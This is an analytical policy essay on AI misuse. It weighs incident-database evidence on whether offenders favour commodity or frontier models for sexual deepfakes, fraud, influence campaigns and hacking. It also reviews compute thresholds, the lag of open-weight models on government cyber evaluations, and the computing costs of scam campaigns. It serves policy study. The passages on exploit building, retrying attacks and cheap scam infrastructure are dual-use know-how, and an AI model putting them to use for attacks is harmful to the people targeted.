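The Grok episode suggests that product design can matter more than model size. Small models had been able to make fake nudes since 2019, but Grok put image editing on a platform where users could already find photos of the people they wanted to target. Users didn't need to install anything or visit a disreputable website, and the results appeared in public. When X limited the feature to paying users, the number of images fell, though X hadn't switched to a less capable model.

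The model's abilities still played some part, because Grok could edit a stranger's photo from a short request, which would have been difficult for a general-purpose image generator a few years earlier. But other frontier developers also offered capable image generators, and a company can choose to refuse requests to undress real people. Hughes and colleagues distinguish harms that require skilled people to adapt a model from harms that a product makes possible "out of the box". They cite Grok as an example of the second kind and note that xAI promoted the generator as having very few restrictions on sexual content.

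This distinction also helps explain why different offenders choose different models. Dark web users who make illegal images of children have a strong reason to learn to run a private model, because using a hosted one could lead to their arrest. Many people on X apparently saw little risk in asking for a bikini picture, even from their own accounts. Hosted models still attracted some interest from dark web users. In January 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation found 16 images on a dark web forum that a user claimed to have made with Grok Imagine. Three were illegal under UK law, but the foundation couldn't verify how the user had made the images.

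It isn't clear whether Grok's image generator was above a compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 is above both the European and American thresholds, but the image generator may be a separate and much smaller model. If so, the compute used for Grok 4 wouldn't count toward it, and the thresholds would have missed the model involved in the episode, even though its developer also had a model above them.

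The scope of California's and New York's laws matters more here than their compute thresholds. Neither law's definition of catastrophic risk covers sexual images, no matter how many are made. Even if Grok's image generator had been trained with far more than 10^26 FLOP, neither law would have required xAI to test whether it would undress people in photos.

European law is less clear. The Internet Watch Foundation interprets the AI Act to mean that child sexual abuse material is a systemic risk, so the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP would have to reduce the risk of its model producing such images. But the code of practice doesn't list this material among the four risks that every signatory must assess, and it is even less clear whether sexualised images of adults would count as a systemic risk. Even under the foundation's interpretation, the duty wouldn't apply to a small open image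 generator unless the Commission designated it as a model with systemic risk.

Small open image generators are below the thresholds, and the American rules wouldn't address sexual images even if these models were above them. Those rules also wouldn't address sexual images made with Grok, even if xAI had to count all the compute behind its products.

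## Does the record show that misuse clusters on commodity models?

The record shows fairly clearly that offenders mostly use open-weight models to make AI-generated sexual images of children. For fraud, influence campaigns and intrusions, it doesn't show which kind of model offenders use most. Too few cases involving biological or chemical weapons are public to show any pattern.

Of the 25 attacks, frauds and campaigns in the earlier table, two (LAMEHUG and PROMPTSPY) involved an identified commodity model, and two involved models at or near the frontier. For the other 21, nobody has published or confirmed enough about the model to tell whether it was a commodity model. The commodity share could therefore be anywhere from 8 percent (2 of 25) to 92 percent (23 of 25). More cases like these would barely narrow the range, because most would lack the same detail.

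### What incident databases record

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere in Google sorted about 200 cases of generative AI misuse that the media had reported between January 2023 and March 2024. They found that most offenders used easily available tools and needed little technical skill. This doesn't show that misuse clusters on commodity models, because ChatGPT was also easy to use, even when it ran one of the best models in the world. The researchers sorted the cases by the offender's tactics and goals, which don't reveal the type of model.

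A later and much larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), also does not classify incidents by model. It combined three public databases into a set of 9,001 AI incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. A language model then coded each incident for the type of harm, who suffered it, and which organisation provided or deployed the AI system.

About 43 percent of the incidents, or 3,828, involved misuse. For 1,706 of those, or 45 percent, the records list no provider or deployer. Even when they list a company, it may not have made the model. If scammers advertise on Facebook with a deepfake, for example, the company listed may be Meta, which ran the adverts.

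None of these studies gives the share of entries that name a model, but the titles in the AI Incident Database, one of the three sources, give a rough idea. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added to the database from May to July 2026. Of the first 122 titles, 20 name ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude or Copilot. Only one gives a model version, GPT-4o, and none names an open-weight model. At least 25 of the 27 titles about scams name no model. The news reports behind an entry can contain more detail than its title, so the number of entries that identify a model could be higher.

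Scam entries differ from other entries because scams leave less evidence of which software was used. When someone consults ChatGPT before a crime, police or relatives may find the conversation on that person's phone. The victim of a voice-clone scam hears only a voice, and police who never find the caller don't learn which software produced it. The AI Incident Database has a standing category for such cases, *Unnamed deepfake technology developers*.

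Even the number of entries on a topic is weak evidence of how common that kind of misuse is. In Atherton's list, 14 of the 25 entries on political influence concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of fake media around an election there and searched for older ones. News coverage creates a similar distortion. Raza (2026) argues in *The Deepfakes We Missed* that a single fake video of a head of state attracts international coverage, while sexual deepfakes of private people and voice-clone scams are mostly reported in periodic totals.

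The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, doesn't establish whether misuse clusters on commodity models. It found that most evidence on harm from fake content comes from incident databases, with little systematic measurement. For cyberattacks, it assesses whether AI contributed to each trend but doesn't separate frontier models from cheaper ones.

### Why misuse of hosted models is easier to find

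Besides monitoring use, a company that hosts a model can watermark its output, which may help investigators trace an image or recording. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that users of open-weight models can remove any labelling built into the weights, and that developers can't trace a particular case of misuse to its source.

A case must also pass other filters before it appears in a database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six: someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's role, record the case and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and consider it within scope. If half the cases that reach each filter pass it, fewer than 2 percent of all cases enter the database.

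An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a database contains 80 cases involving hosted models and 20 involving open ones. Suppose also that 20 percent of hosted misuse reaches the database but only 2 percent of open misuse does. To estimate the true number of cases, divide the recorded number by the share that gets recorded:

Hosted: 80 ÷ 0.20 = 400

Open: 20 ÷ 0.02 = 1,000

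Here, hosted misuse is ten times as likely as other misuse to reach the database, so hosted models account for 80 percent of the recorded cases but only 29 percent of the true total. The database has four times as many hosted cases as other cases, so other misuse is actually more common whenever hosted misuse is more than four times as likely to be recorded.

The same test can be applied to the 25 real cases. Seventeen involved only hosted models, and one, LAMEHUG, involved only an open-weight model, so the ranking would reverse if hosted misuse were more than 17 times as likely as open-weight misuse to become public. Three other cases may have combined several models, including an open-weight or uncensored one. If all three count as open, the ratio is 17 to 4, and the ranking would reverse if hosted misuse were just over four times as likely to become public. The tenfold difference in the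 invented example would reverse the ranking only if at least one of the three counts as open.

Nobody has measured the real difference. The forum study by Hughes and colleagues didn't depend on companies' logs and still found that offenders mostly adopted mainstream products, which is some evidence against a reversal among ordinary hackers.

New reporting rules may make the imbalance worse, because the EU, California and New York require incident reports mainly from frontier developers. Officials will therefore learn more about incidents involving frontier models but will not get similar reports about most commodity models. Mengesha and colleagues note that none of these laws requires the reports to be made public.

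### Share, rate and severity

Popular products also appear often in the record because many people use them. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users in December 2025. To tell whether a type of model attracts an unusual amount of misuse, we have to divide the number of cases by the number of users. The table continues the example, and all its numbers are invented.

| | Hosted models | Open models |
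|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 80 | 20 |
| Share of cases recorded | 20 percent | 2 percent |
| True cases | 400 | 1,000 |
| Users | 500 million | 10 million |
| Recorded cases per million users | 0.16 | 2 |
| True cases per million users | 0.8 | 100 |

Even if the database had missed no cases and hosted models really accounted for 80 percent of misuse, open models would still have 12.5 times as many cases per user. Correcting for missed cases raises this to 125 times. Investigators can use the share of misuse to see where most cases are, and the rate to see how common misuse is among each model's users. A higher rate doesn't show that the model caused the misuse, because people who already plan to commit a crime may choose an open model to avoid monitoring, and might use a hosted one if they had to.

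Although it isn't about misuse, Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm shows why the distinction matters. They estimated that American users had 2.4 million conversations in 2024 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and 4 million in 2025. But conversations in which people sought support about self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million over the same period, so the share that went badly fell from about 60 percent to 33 percent. A similar calculation for commodity models needs a count of their users, and nobody can count people who run private copies.

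Incident counts also don't measure severity. The $25 million fraud at Arup and the roughly $2,000 that a resident of Indore, India, lost to a relative's cloned voice would each count as one incident. Some entries cover many victims. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 entries on deepfake investment scams in 2025, and a language model estimated that these covered anywhere from 23 to 970,166 victims. A type of model could be involved in most incidents but little of the damage, or the reverse.

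### Sexual images

The evidence that misuse clusters on commodity models is strongest for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concludes that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it. The Internet Watch Foundation's observations agree, but the two sources may not be independent because few organisations monitor this material.

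For sexual deepfakes more broadly, *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) identifies fine-tuned versions of open-weight models as a major source. It describes xAI's Grok Imagine as fairly unusual among hosted frontier video generators because xAI deliberately allowed sexual content. But Grok's public account on X posted so many sexualised images that hosted models might rank first by number of images, even if most offenders who make illegal images of children use open models.

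Surveys of victims can't show whether misuse clusters on commodity models. In one survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 percent said someone had made intimate images of them without consent, but few victims could know which model the person used. Police could find out from suspects' devices. Atherton's list includes two American prosecutions over sexual deepfakes of adults and the case of a Pennsylvania man who allegedly used Grok to make sexual images of children. If police recorded the model in every such case, or noted that they couldn't identify it, a few hundred cases would give a much better answer. To identify the models behind nudify services, investigators would need the operators' software or hosting bills.

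### Fraud

Commodity models can do much of the work in a scam, but the record doesn't show that scammers mostly use them. The FBI's 2025 report on internet crime had a section on AI for the first time. About 4,400 of roughly 73,000 investment fraud complaints, or 6 percent, mentioned AI. That count depends on victims noticing or suspecting AI, and it doesn't show which models scammers used. Most victims also never complain. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8 percent of US consumer fraud victims contact a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles complaints about companies.

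Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out whether deepfake investment scams were becoming more harmful per attempt and concluded that the evidence couldn't support an answer. Separating the scams by type of model would need even more data.

The best sources on which models scammers use are probably the businesses that supply them. Atherton's list includes 007TG, a reportedly AI-powered platform used by scam networks with links to $75 million in proceeds. Such a platform has to run a model itself or pay someone else to, so its servers or invoices should show which model it uses. Hosted providers could also publish which model versions scammers used before being banned.

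### Influence campaigns

The record doesn't show that misuse clusters on either commodity or frontier models. Most public cases involve ChatGPT and Claude, but OpenAI and Anthropic reported those cases themselves. The strongest sign of large-scale use of open models, from the Chinese campaign against Takaichi, remains unconfirmed.

The record also gives little reason to think a better model would have made most of these campaigns more effective. Raza found no documented case in which a deepfake video decisively changed a national election in 2024. The closest candidate was a fake audio recording before Slovakia's September 2023 election, but its effect is uncertain.

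To test the claim, a social media company could draw a random sample of posts from campaigns it had removed, and the main AI providers could search their logs for matching text. OpenAI has already matched some of its users' output to posts on X. The share of posts that matched no provider's logs would be an upper limit on the share written by privately run open models, since people or smaller providers' models would have written some of them. Editing and translation would hide some matches, and searching users' conversations raises privacy concerns.

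### Intrusion

Most of the known cases involve hosted models, including some of the best available. This is evidence against the idea that hackers avoid frontier companies, but it doesn't show how many use open models without a provider monitoring them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers can move their AI use entirely offline with capable open-weight models.

Larger datasets can miss this offline use too. The 2026 edition of Verizon's annual study of security breaches included data on 793 offenders whom Anthropic had caught misusing Claude. The median offender had sought help with about 15 different hacking techniques. Because the sample includes only Claude users, it can't show how many other offenders chose a different model.

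The rest of Verizon's study would be a better place to look. It covers more than 31,000 security incidents, with data from investigators, insurers and police as well as Verizon's own staff. If investigators recorded any AI model they found, and recorded when they found none or couldn't tell, the study would no longer depend on which AI company happened to detect the attacker. Attackers who left no trace of their model would still be missing, but we would know how many cases fell into that group.

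### Biological and chemical weapons

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* bases its assessment of these weapons on tests of models and studies of how much the models help people. Without a reasonable number of real cases, the record can't show whether this kind of misuse clusters on commodity models.

Dangerous tools exist outside the largest language models. The report cites a study of AI tools for biology that rated 23 percent of the best-performing ones as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3 percent of 375 such tools had any safeguards. These figures measure availability, and they would matter more if investigators had found that people planning attacks had the tools.

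Even good reporting might never produce enough cases to calculate a useful percentage. Governments may know of plots that haven't become public. They could publish which models the suspects consulted and whether the answers helped, without the technical details. A handful of such cases would be more informative than a large count of people asking chatbots about poisons, because many of them are students, novelists or just curious.

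## What can cheap models do, and how soon do they catch up?

A model that runs on a laptop can already write scam emails and political posts, and other small models make fake images and voices. Breaking into computer networks is harder, and the open-weight models closest to the frontier at this are large and need data-centre chips. In 2026 tests, the best of these were usually about four to seven months behind the best closed models.

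### How much ability fits on a laptop

Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, calls a model "low-compute" if it has fewer than 30 billion parameters. A 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop.

To see how quickly such models were improving, Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 open models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard. Each model's score was its average on six tests, which covered skills such as instruction following, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. For each date, Puri took the models above a given score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. Among models scoring above 35 percent, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

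Puri saw the same trend in Meta's Llama family, where models of every size improved until they all scored around 45 percent. Hosted models also became cheaper. GPT-4 cost $120 per million output tokens in early 2023, while GPT-4.1, which performs about as well on many tests, costs roughly a fifteenth as much.

The tenfold fall doesn't mean that a laptop could match the frontier a year later. A score of 35 percent was well below the leaderboard's top score of 52 percent, and the leaderboard covered only open models. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to the tests, which raises scores without making a model more useful. The paper came out in January 2026, but Puri seems to have gathered the data by about May 2025, so the pace may have changed since.

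### The computing cost of a scam

Puri then estimated how much computing an offender would need for four campaigns:

- targeted scam emails to about 1,000 employees, modelled on a 2015 fraud that cost the networking company Ubiquiti more than $46 million
- a network of fake accounts, modelled on one that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum
- about 100,000 fake nude images
- a phone scam in which a cloned voice replies in real time

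Puri measured the work of generating text, images and speech on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and ran many simulations with different model sizes and message lengths. Puri then widened the range of results tenfold in each direction to allow for anything the simulations left out.

The fake accounts show how little computing this takes. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. At the top of Puri's ranges, the campaign has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each and a model with 30 billion parameters:

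100,000 × 100 × 2 × (3 × 10^10) = 6 × 10^17 FLOP

Spread over 15 days, that is about 4.6 × 10^11 operations per second, or 3 percent of a V100's rated speed. Puri's tenfold allowance raises this to about 30 percent.

The phone scam is harder because each reply has to come within a second or two. To generate each token, the chip has to read all of the model's parameters from memory. A reply of 30 tokens in one second from an uncompressed 30-billion-parameter model would require reading 1,800 gigabytes per second, about twice what a V100 can manage. A 7-billion-parameter model would require only 420 gigabytes per second. Puri estimates that ten V100s, which together cost thousands of dollars second-hand, could run all four campaigns, even at the highest estimates.

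These simulations estimate what a campaign would cost but don't test whether it would work. Puri assumes that models under 30 billion parameters write and speak well enough for these campaigns, and notes that nobody has fully proved this. The Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit accounts also predate modern language models, so people could evidently run such campaigns without them, and a model would mainly save labour.

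Puri also compared the campaigns with ordinary uses of AI, to see whether a limit on computing could stop the campaigns without stopping the ordinary uses. The table adds figures for the fake accounts, calculated from Puri's ranges.

| Use | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing calls at a 20-seat call centre for 8 hours | 10 to 100 |
| Screening a 1,000-person company's email for phishing for 8 hours | 100 to 1,000 |
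| Recognising objects for a self-driving car for 4 hours | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Fake accounts modelled on the Brexit campaign | 10,000 to 600,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Training a system that recommends adverts | 1 million to 10 million |

The fake accounts take more computing than the call centre or the email screening, and their range overlaps with the figures for the self-driving car and the proteins, so Puri is wrong to conclude that every ordinary use takes more computing than every campaign. Puri's figure for email screening also looks too low. It is based on 800,000 tokens, but a thousand employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each makes 10 million. Screening 10 million tokens takes about 10,000 trillion operations, which is the bottom of the range for the fake accounts.

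Puri's broader argument still holds after these corrections. A computing limit low enough to stop the fake accounts would also stop a biologist from predicting protein structures, so how much computing someone uses is a poor way to tell offenders from everyone else.

### Persuasion and model size

Scams and influence campaigns depend on persuading people, and larger models seem only slightly better at this. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 24 language models of very different sizes in *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (2025). The models wrote 720 messages on ten American political issues, and almost 26,000 people took part. The best models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Puri notes that models with just 7 billion parameters did as well as many larger ones.

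Much of the remaining difference came from whether a message was coherent and stayed on topic. Once the researchers adjusted for this, model size no longer had a clear effect. A small model therefore has to be good enough to write such a message, but more parameters beyond that add little.

A single message is a limited test, because a scammer or campaigner may talk with someone for days. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) studied conversations between 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Both mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Someone with a downloaded model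 can use both the extra training and the better instructions without any provider noticing.

The evidence on phishing is less direct. Puri cites research in which Claude 3.5 wrote targeted phishing emails as persuasive as those by human experts, and adds that several open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. But an answer that people like isn't necessarily a convincing scam, so testing small models on phishing emails would give much better evidence.

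### Hacking with and without help

Hacking is a harder test of a cheap model than writing, because an attack on a computer either works or fails. Results also depend on how much help the tester gives. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), the help was a set of security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users of its Firefox browser. A fix shows an attacker roughly where the flaw is.

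GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, worked out the flaws from these fixes and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. With about $1,000 of computing, it could make a web page that stole files and saved passwords from anyone who opened it. Giving the model the fixes was realistic, since real attackers can read them too. But finding an unknown flaw is harder than exploiting a newly repaired one.

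GLM-5.3 isn't a small model in Puri's sense, and lighter models do worse. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) tested models on ten scenarios in which they had to find and exploit a weakness. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the lighter of DeepSeek's two V4 models, never achieved a full exploit.

The larger V4 Pro did better, and it tended to succeed in different scenarios from GLM-5.1, another open model. When Lebovic took the better of their two results in each scenario, the combined score matched Claude Opus 4.7's. A full round of tests cost $3.57 with V4 Pro and $129.24 with Opus. The combined score gives the open models two chances to Opus's one, and ten scenarios is a very small sample. Still, an attacker could also run both models and keep whichever attack works.

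### The lag in July 2026

The most detailed measurement of the capability lag in hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a website or analysing a program without its source code. Eighteen required a technical background but little security experience, while eight would normally require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

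The second kind was an attack on a simulated network. In the one AISI describes most fully, "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a company's network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
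|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | simulated network | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. That range leaves out the last row of the table. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and wasn't at the frontier even then, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the simulated network. AISI considers the networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. A model may also get stuck on a network because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

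The method also tends to give the shortest lag, because AISI compares a new open model with the most recent closed model that the open one matches. GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched closed models from February on the short tasks, which gives a lag of four months. But if a closed model had gained some lesser ability in December that no open model had before GLM-5.2, that ability would have taken six months to reach open models.

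The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached the same result for hacking with different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

CAISI's scores also show why Puri's warning about benchmarks matters. On a public test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and Claude Mythos Preview, one of the best closed models, scored 93. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Mythos Preview 80. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. Public tests are also often too easy to separate the best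 models, which would make a lag look shorter than it is.

Measurements of general ability don't show the lag between open and closed models shrinking. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. It reports an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI had found in October 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier estimated four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. Each estimate depends on a handful of models, so a difference of a month or two means little.

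### What a run costs

The open models in AISI's study were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI didn't use the developers' own services for the open models, so its actual costs may have differed.

The $1.19 is 71 times cheaper than the $85, but V4-Pro also got less far. AISI compared the models more fairly by using only short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. For work it can do reliably, V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. An attacker using V4-Pro could try the same weakness on dozens of targets for the cost of trying it on one with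 Opus 4.5.

These savings matter less to criminals who use stolen keys than to someone who wants to run many attacks for a long time without depending on a stolen account that its owner could close.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, shortly after AISI's study. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

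Whether Kimi K3 had caught up depends on whether having an ability means succeeding once or succeeding reliably. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and an open-weight model first did so only about three months later. But the best closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten attempts. Kimi K3 made so few attempts that its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

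Kimi K3 was also much weaker at building exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw. The governments used ExploitBench, a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable copy of that software and the fix for the flaw, then has to build the most powerful attack it can. The most serious result is running code of the attacker's choice, because this can give the attacker control of the target. The best models achieved this in about 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 achieved it in none.

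GLM-5.3 seems to have closed much of this gap a month later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, find that it can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had restricted access to Mythos Preview because it expected this ability to spread. However, other testers also found that GLM-5.3 was a large step forward:

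- CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found its ability to develop attack code more than twice that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).
- The security company Irregular found that it could complete 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, though still behind the leading models.

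GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives it a longer lag. This is probably because Barry uses an index that combines several hacking tests, while Fasano and colleagues focus on one ability. A model can catch up at building exploits before it catches up at everything else an attacker has to do.

For offenders, the practical lag may be shorter than any of these figures. CAISI and AISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, but the public versions have those safeguards and may refuse an offender's requests.

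Most of the models that are catching up are large. Kimi K3, for example, can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network by itself. It is very probably below the American compute threshold and very probably above the European one.

Test results also don't show how much damage these models cause. In early autumn, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos Preview and that little had visibly changed in the month after its release. After a series of critical software flaws came to light in October, Lambert was less confident but largely kept to this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). A working exploit is one part of an attack, and the other parts can be hard for different reasons. In the Firefox case, for example, the attacker would still have to get people to visit the malicious page.

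### Why abilities spread

Cheap models catch up partly because algorithms improve. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. At those rates, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 FLOP in about 15 to 40 months.

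This is slower than the tenfold yearly fall in size that Puri found, but the two are compatible because training compute also depends on the amount of text. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on three times the text, takes up a tenth of the memory but needs only 70 percent less training compute. Developers have good reason to do this, because they train a model once, and a smaller model needs less memory and compute every time someone runs it.

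Distillation is another cause. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had a 235-billion-parameter model answer up to 1.3 million questions twice, once with its reasoning written out and once with only the answer. They then trained small models on one set or the other. On mathematics problems without multiple-choice options, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning scored 55 percent, slightly more than a 14-billion-parameter model trained only on answers. When trained on the reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 75 percent, still below the original model's 92 percent.

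Written-out reasoning was 5 to 20 times longer than plain answers, so both training and use took more compute. For the same amount of training compute, training a larger model on plain answers usually worked better. An offender with one laptop faces a different tradeoff, because memory limits the size of the model but slow answers may be acceptable. Small models trained only on mathematical reasoning also became worse at general tasks.

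Distillation may also help explain which abilities spread slowly. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, accused Moonshot AI of distilling from Anthropic. It suggests that this fits Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. Through distillation, a small or new model can learn only from the answers it gets, so a closed model that refuses to write exploits would pass on less of that ability. This is plausible, but Moonshot AI may also have put less effort into training Kimi K3 for security work.

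Cheaper hardware helps offenders both when they run models on their own laptops and when they rent data-centre chips. Puri shows that the graphics chips in ordinary MacBooks have become steadily faster, and US export controls don't restrict them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on some of Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips. Few offenders own such chips, but others can rent them or pay a company that hosts the model. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3's licence allows anyone to use and modify the model, though some hosting companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot AI.

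Finally, users can spend more computation when they run a model. The simplest way is to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If Kimi K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is 10 percent, it has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 90 percent chance in 22. Repeated attempts work for hacking because an attacker can easily tell when one has succeeded. They would work less well on a real network, where a failed attempt might alert the defenders. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Repetition also does little for a model whose chance of success is close to zero, as Kimi K3's seemed to be for the hardest exploits.

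A model can also work on one attempt for longer. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, where length is how long a human expert would take. For GPT-5.3-Codex, this was 3.1 hours. When the researchers let it retry its failures with up to 10 million tokens, the length rose to 10.5 hours. Among models released since 2024, the length has doubled every 5.7 months, so the extra computation was equivalent to about ten months of progress. The open model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the frontier, or one doubling. An attacker who runs an older model with a lot of computation could therefore outperform someone who uses the best model briefly, but people with the best model can use more computation too.

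### Efficiency also helps the leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown make a similar point about training in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). More efficient training lets more people afford a model with a given level of performance (the "access effect"), but it also gives everyone better performance from the same budget (the "performance effect"). The developers with the most compute can therefore use the same improvements to reach new abilities first.

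Suppose that one developer can afford 10^24 FLOP and another 10^26, and that training efficiency triples every year. After a year, the smaller developer can train a model that would once have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the larger one 3 × 10^26. On an unchanged budget, the smaller developer takes just over four years to match the larger one's original model. By then, the larger developer can also train a model that would once have taken a hundred times its budget. In practice its lead may grow, because frontier developers increase their training compute four- or fivefold each year, according to estimates that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite. Distillation and open releases help to narrow the gap by letting people use abilities they could not have afforded to develop.

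Recent tests show both effects. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in July, but AISI had already begun building harder networks. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of OpenAI's newest models broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

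How much each of the two effects matters depends on the crime. A scam message that was convincing in 2025 will probably still convince people in 2027, so a fraudster gains from wider access even if better models now exist. An attack on software can stop working once somebody with a better model finds the flaw and users install the fix. The usefulness of a cheap model for hacking therefore depends on how far it is behind the best models, as well as on how capable it is.

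## Do the worst harms still require frontier models?

The most dangerous new hacking abilities still appear first in frontier models, though some reach open-weight models within about four months. Researchers don't yet know how much even the best language models help a novice with the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. These findings matter because people defend frontier thresholds as a way to spot rare, catastrophic dangers early, not as a way to stop everyday crime.

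### The case for testing the largest models

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in the AI newsletter Transformer, concedes that compute thresholds are poorly suited to non-consensual sexual images. The essay is about "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models don't have yet but may soon develop, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. If thresholds are meant to address those risks, a fraudster's use of a small model doesn't show that they have failed.

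The argument starts from the observation that the most capable language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. A new danger will therefore probably appear first in one of those models, and somebody should test them before release. Testing every new model would be slow and expensive, so regulators use compute to choose which ones to test, and the results determine whether a model needs restrictions. If a whole generation of models proves harmless, regulators can raise the compute threshold.

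Testing only the models above a threshold can save a lot of money. Suppose developers release 2,000 models a year, 20 of them above the threshold, and thorough testing costs $500,000 per model. Testing them all would cost $1 billion, while testing only the 20 would cost $10 million. The saving is worthwhile if very few of the other 1,980 models have a dangerous ability that nobody has already found in a larger model.

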